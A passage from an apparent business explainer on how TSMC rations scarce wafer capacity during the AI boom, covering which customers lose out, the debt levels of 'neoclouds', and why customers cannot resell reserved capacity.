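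| Designer of cheap phone chips | Keeps some capacity if TSMC values the relationship | Likely to lose its wafers to AI companies |

Well-funded start-ups lose the most from rationing. Their investors might be willing to pay 50% more for wafers, but they can't buy a 20-year relationship with TSMC. Wei sees less of a problem. When an analyst asked him in July about TSMC's growing dependence on a few customers, he replied that AI had many new players, some of them growing very fast.

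Poorly funded companies would struggle under either system, and the reported credit limits make rationing harder on them. Unnamed supply-chain sources cited by 东方财富网 expect large AI projects to get wafers first and small ones to have much more trouble getting them. The same caution could affect "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out AI computing. The article cites a broker's estimate that four of them had net debt of about 7.5 times their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, against 0.1 times for six large technology companies. A chip designer that sells mainly to neoclouds may therefore have trouble convincing TSMC that its orders are safe, even if its own finances are sound.

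Rationing also makes reservation mistakes harder to correct. In principle TSMC doesn't let customers sublet or auction their capacity, according to 东方财富网, although a few can work together by licensing masks, the templates that print a chip's circuits. A company that reserved too much can't simply sell its place to one that reserved too little. It has to give the capacity back to TSMC, if its contract allows that, and TSMC decides who gets it next.
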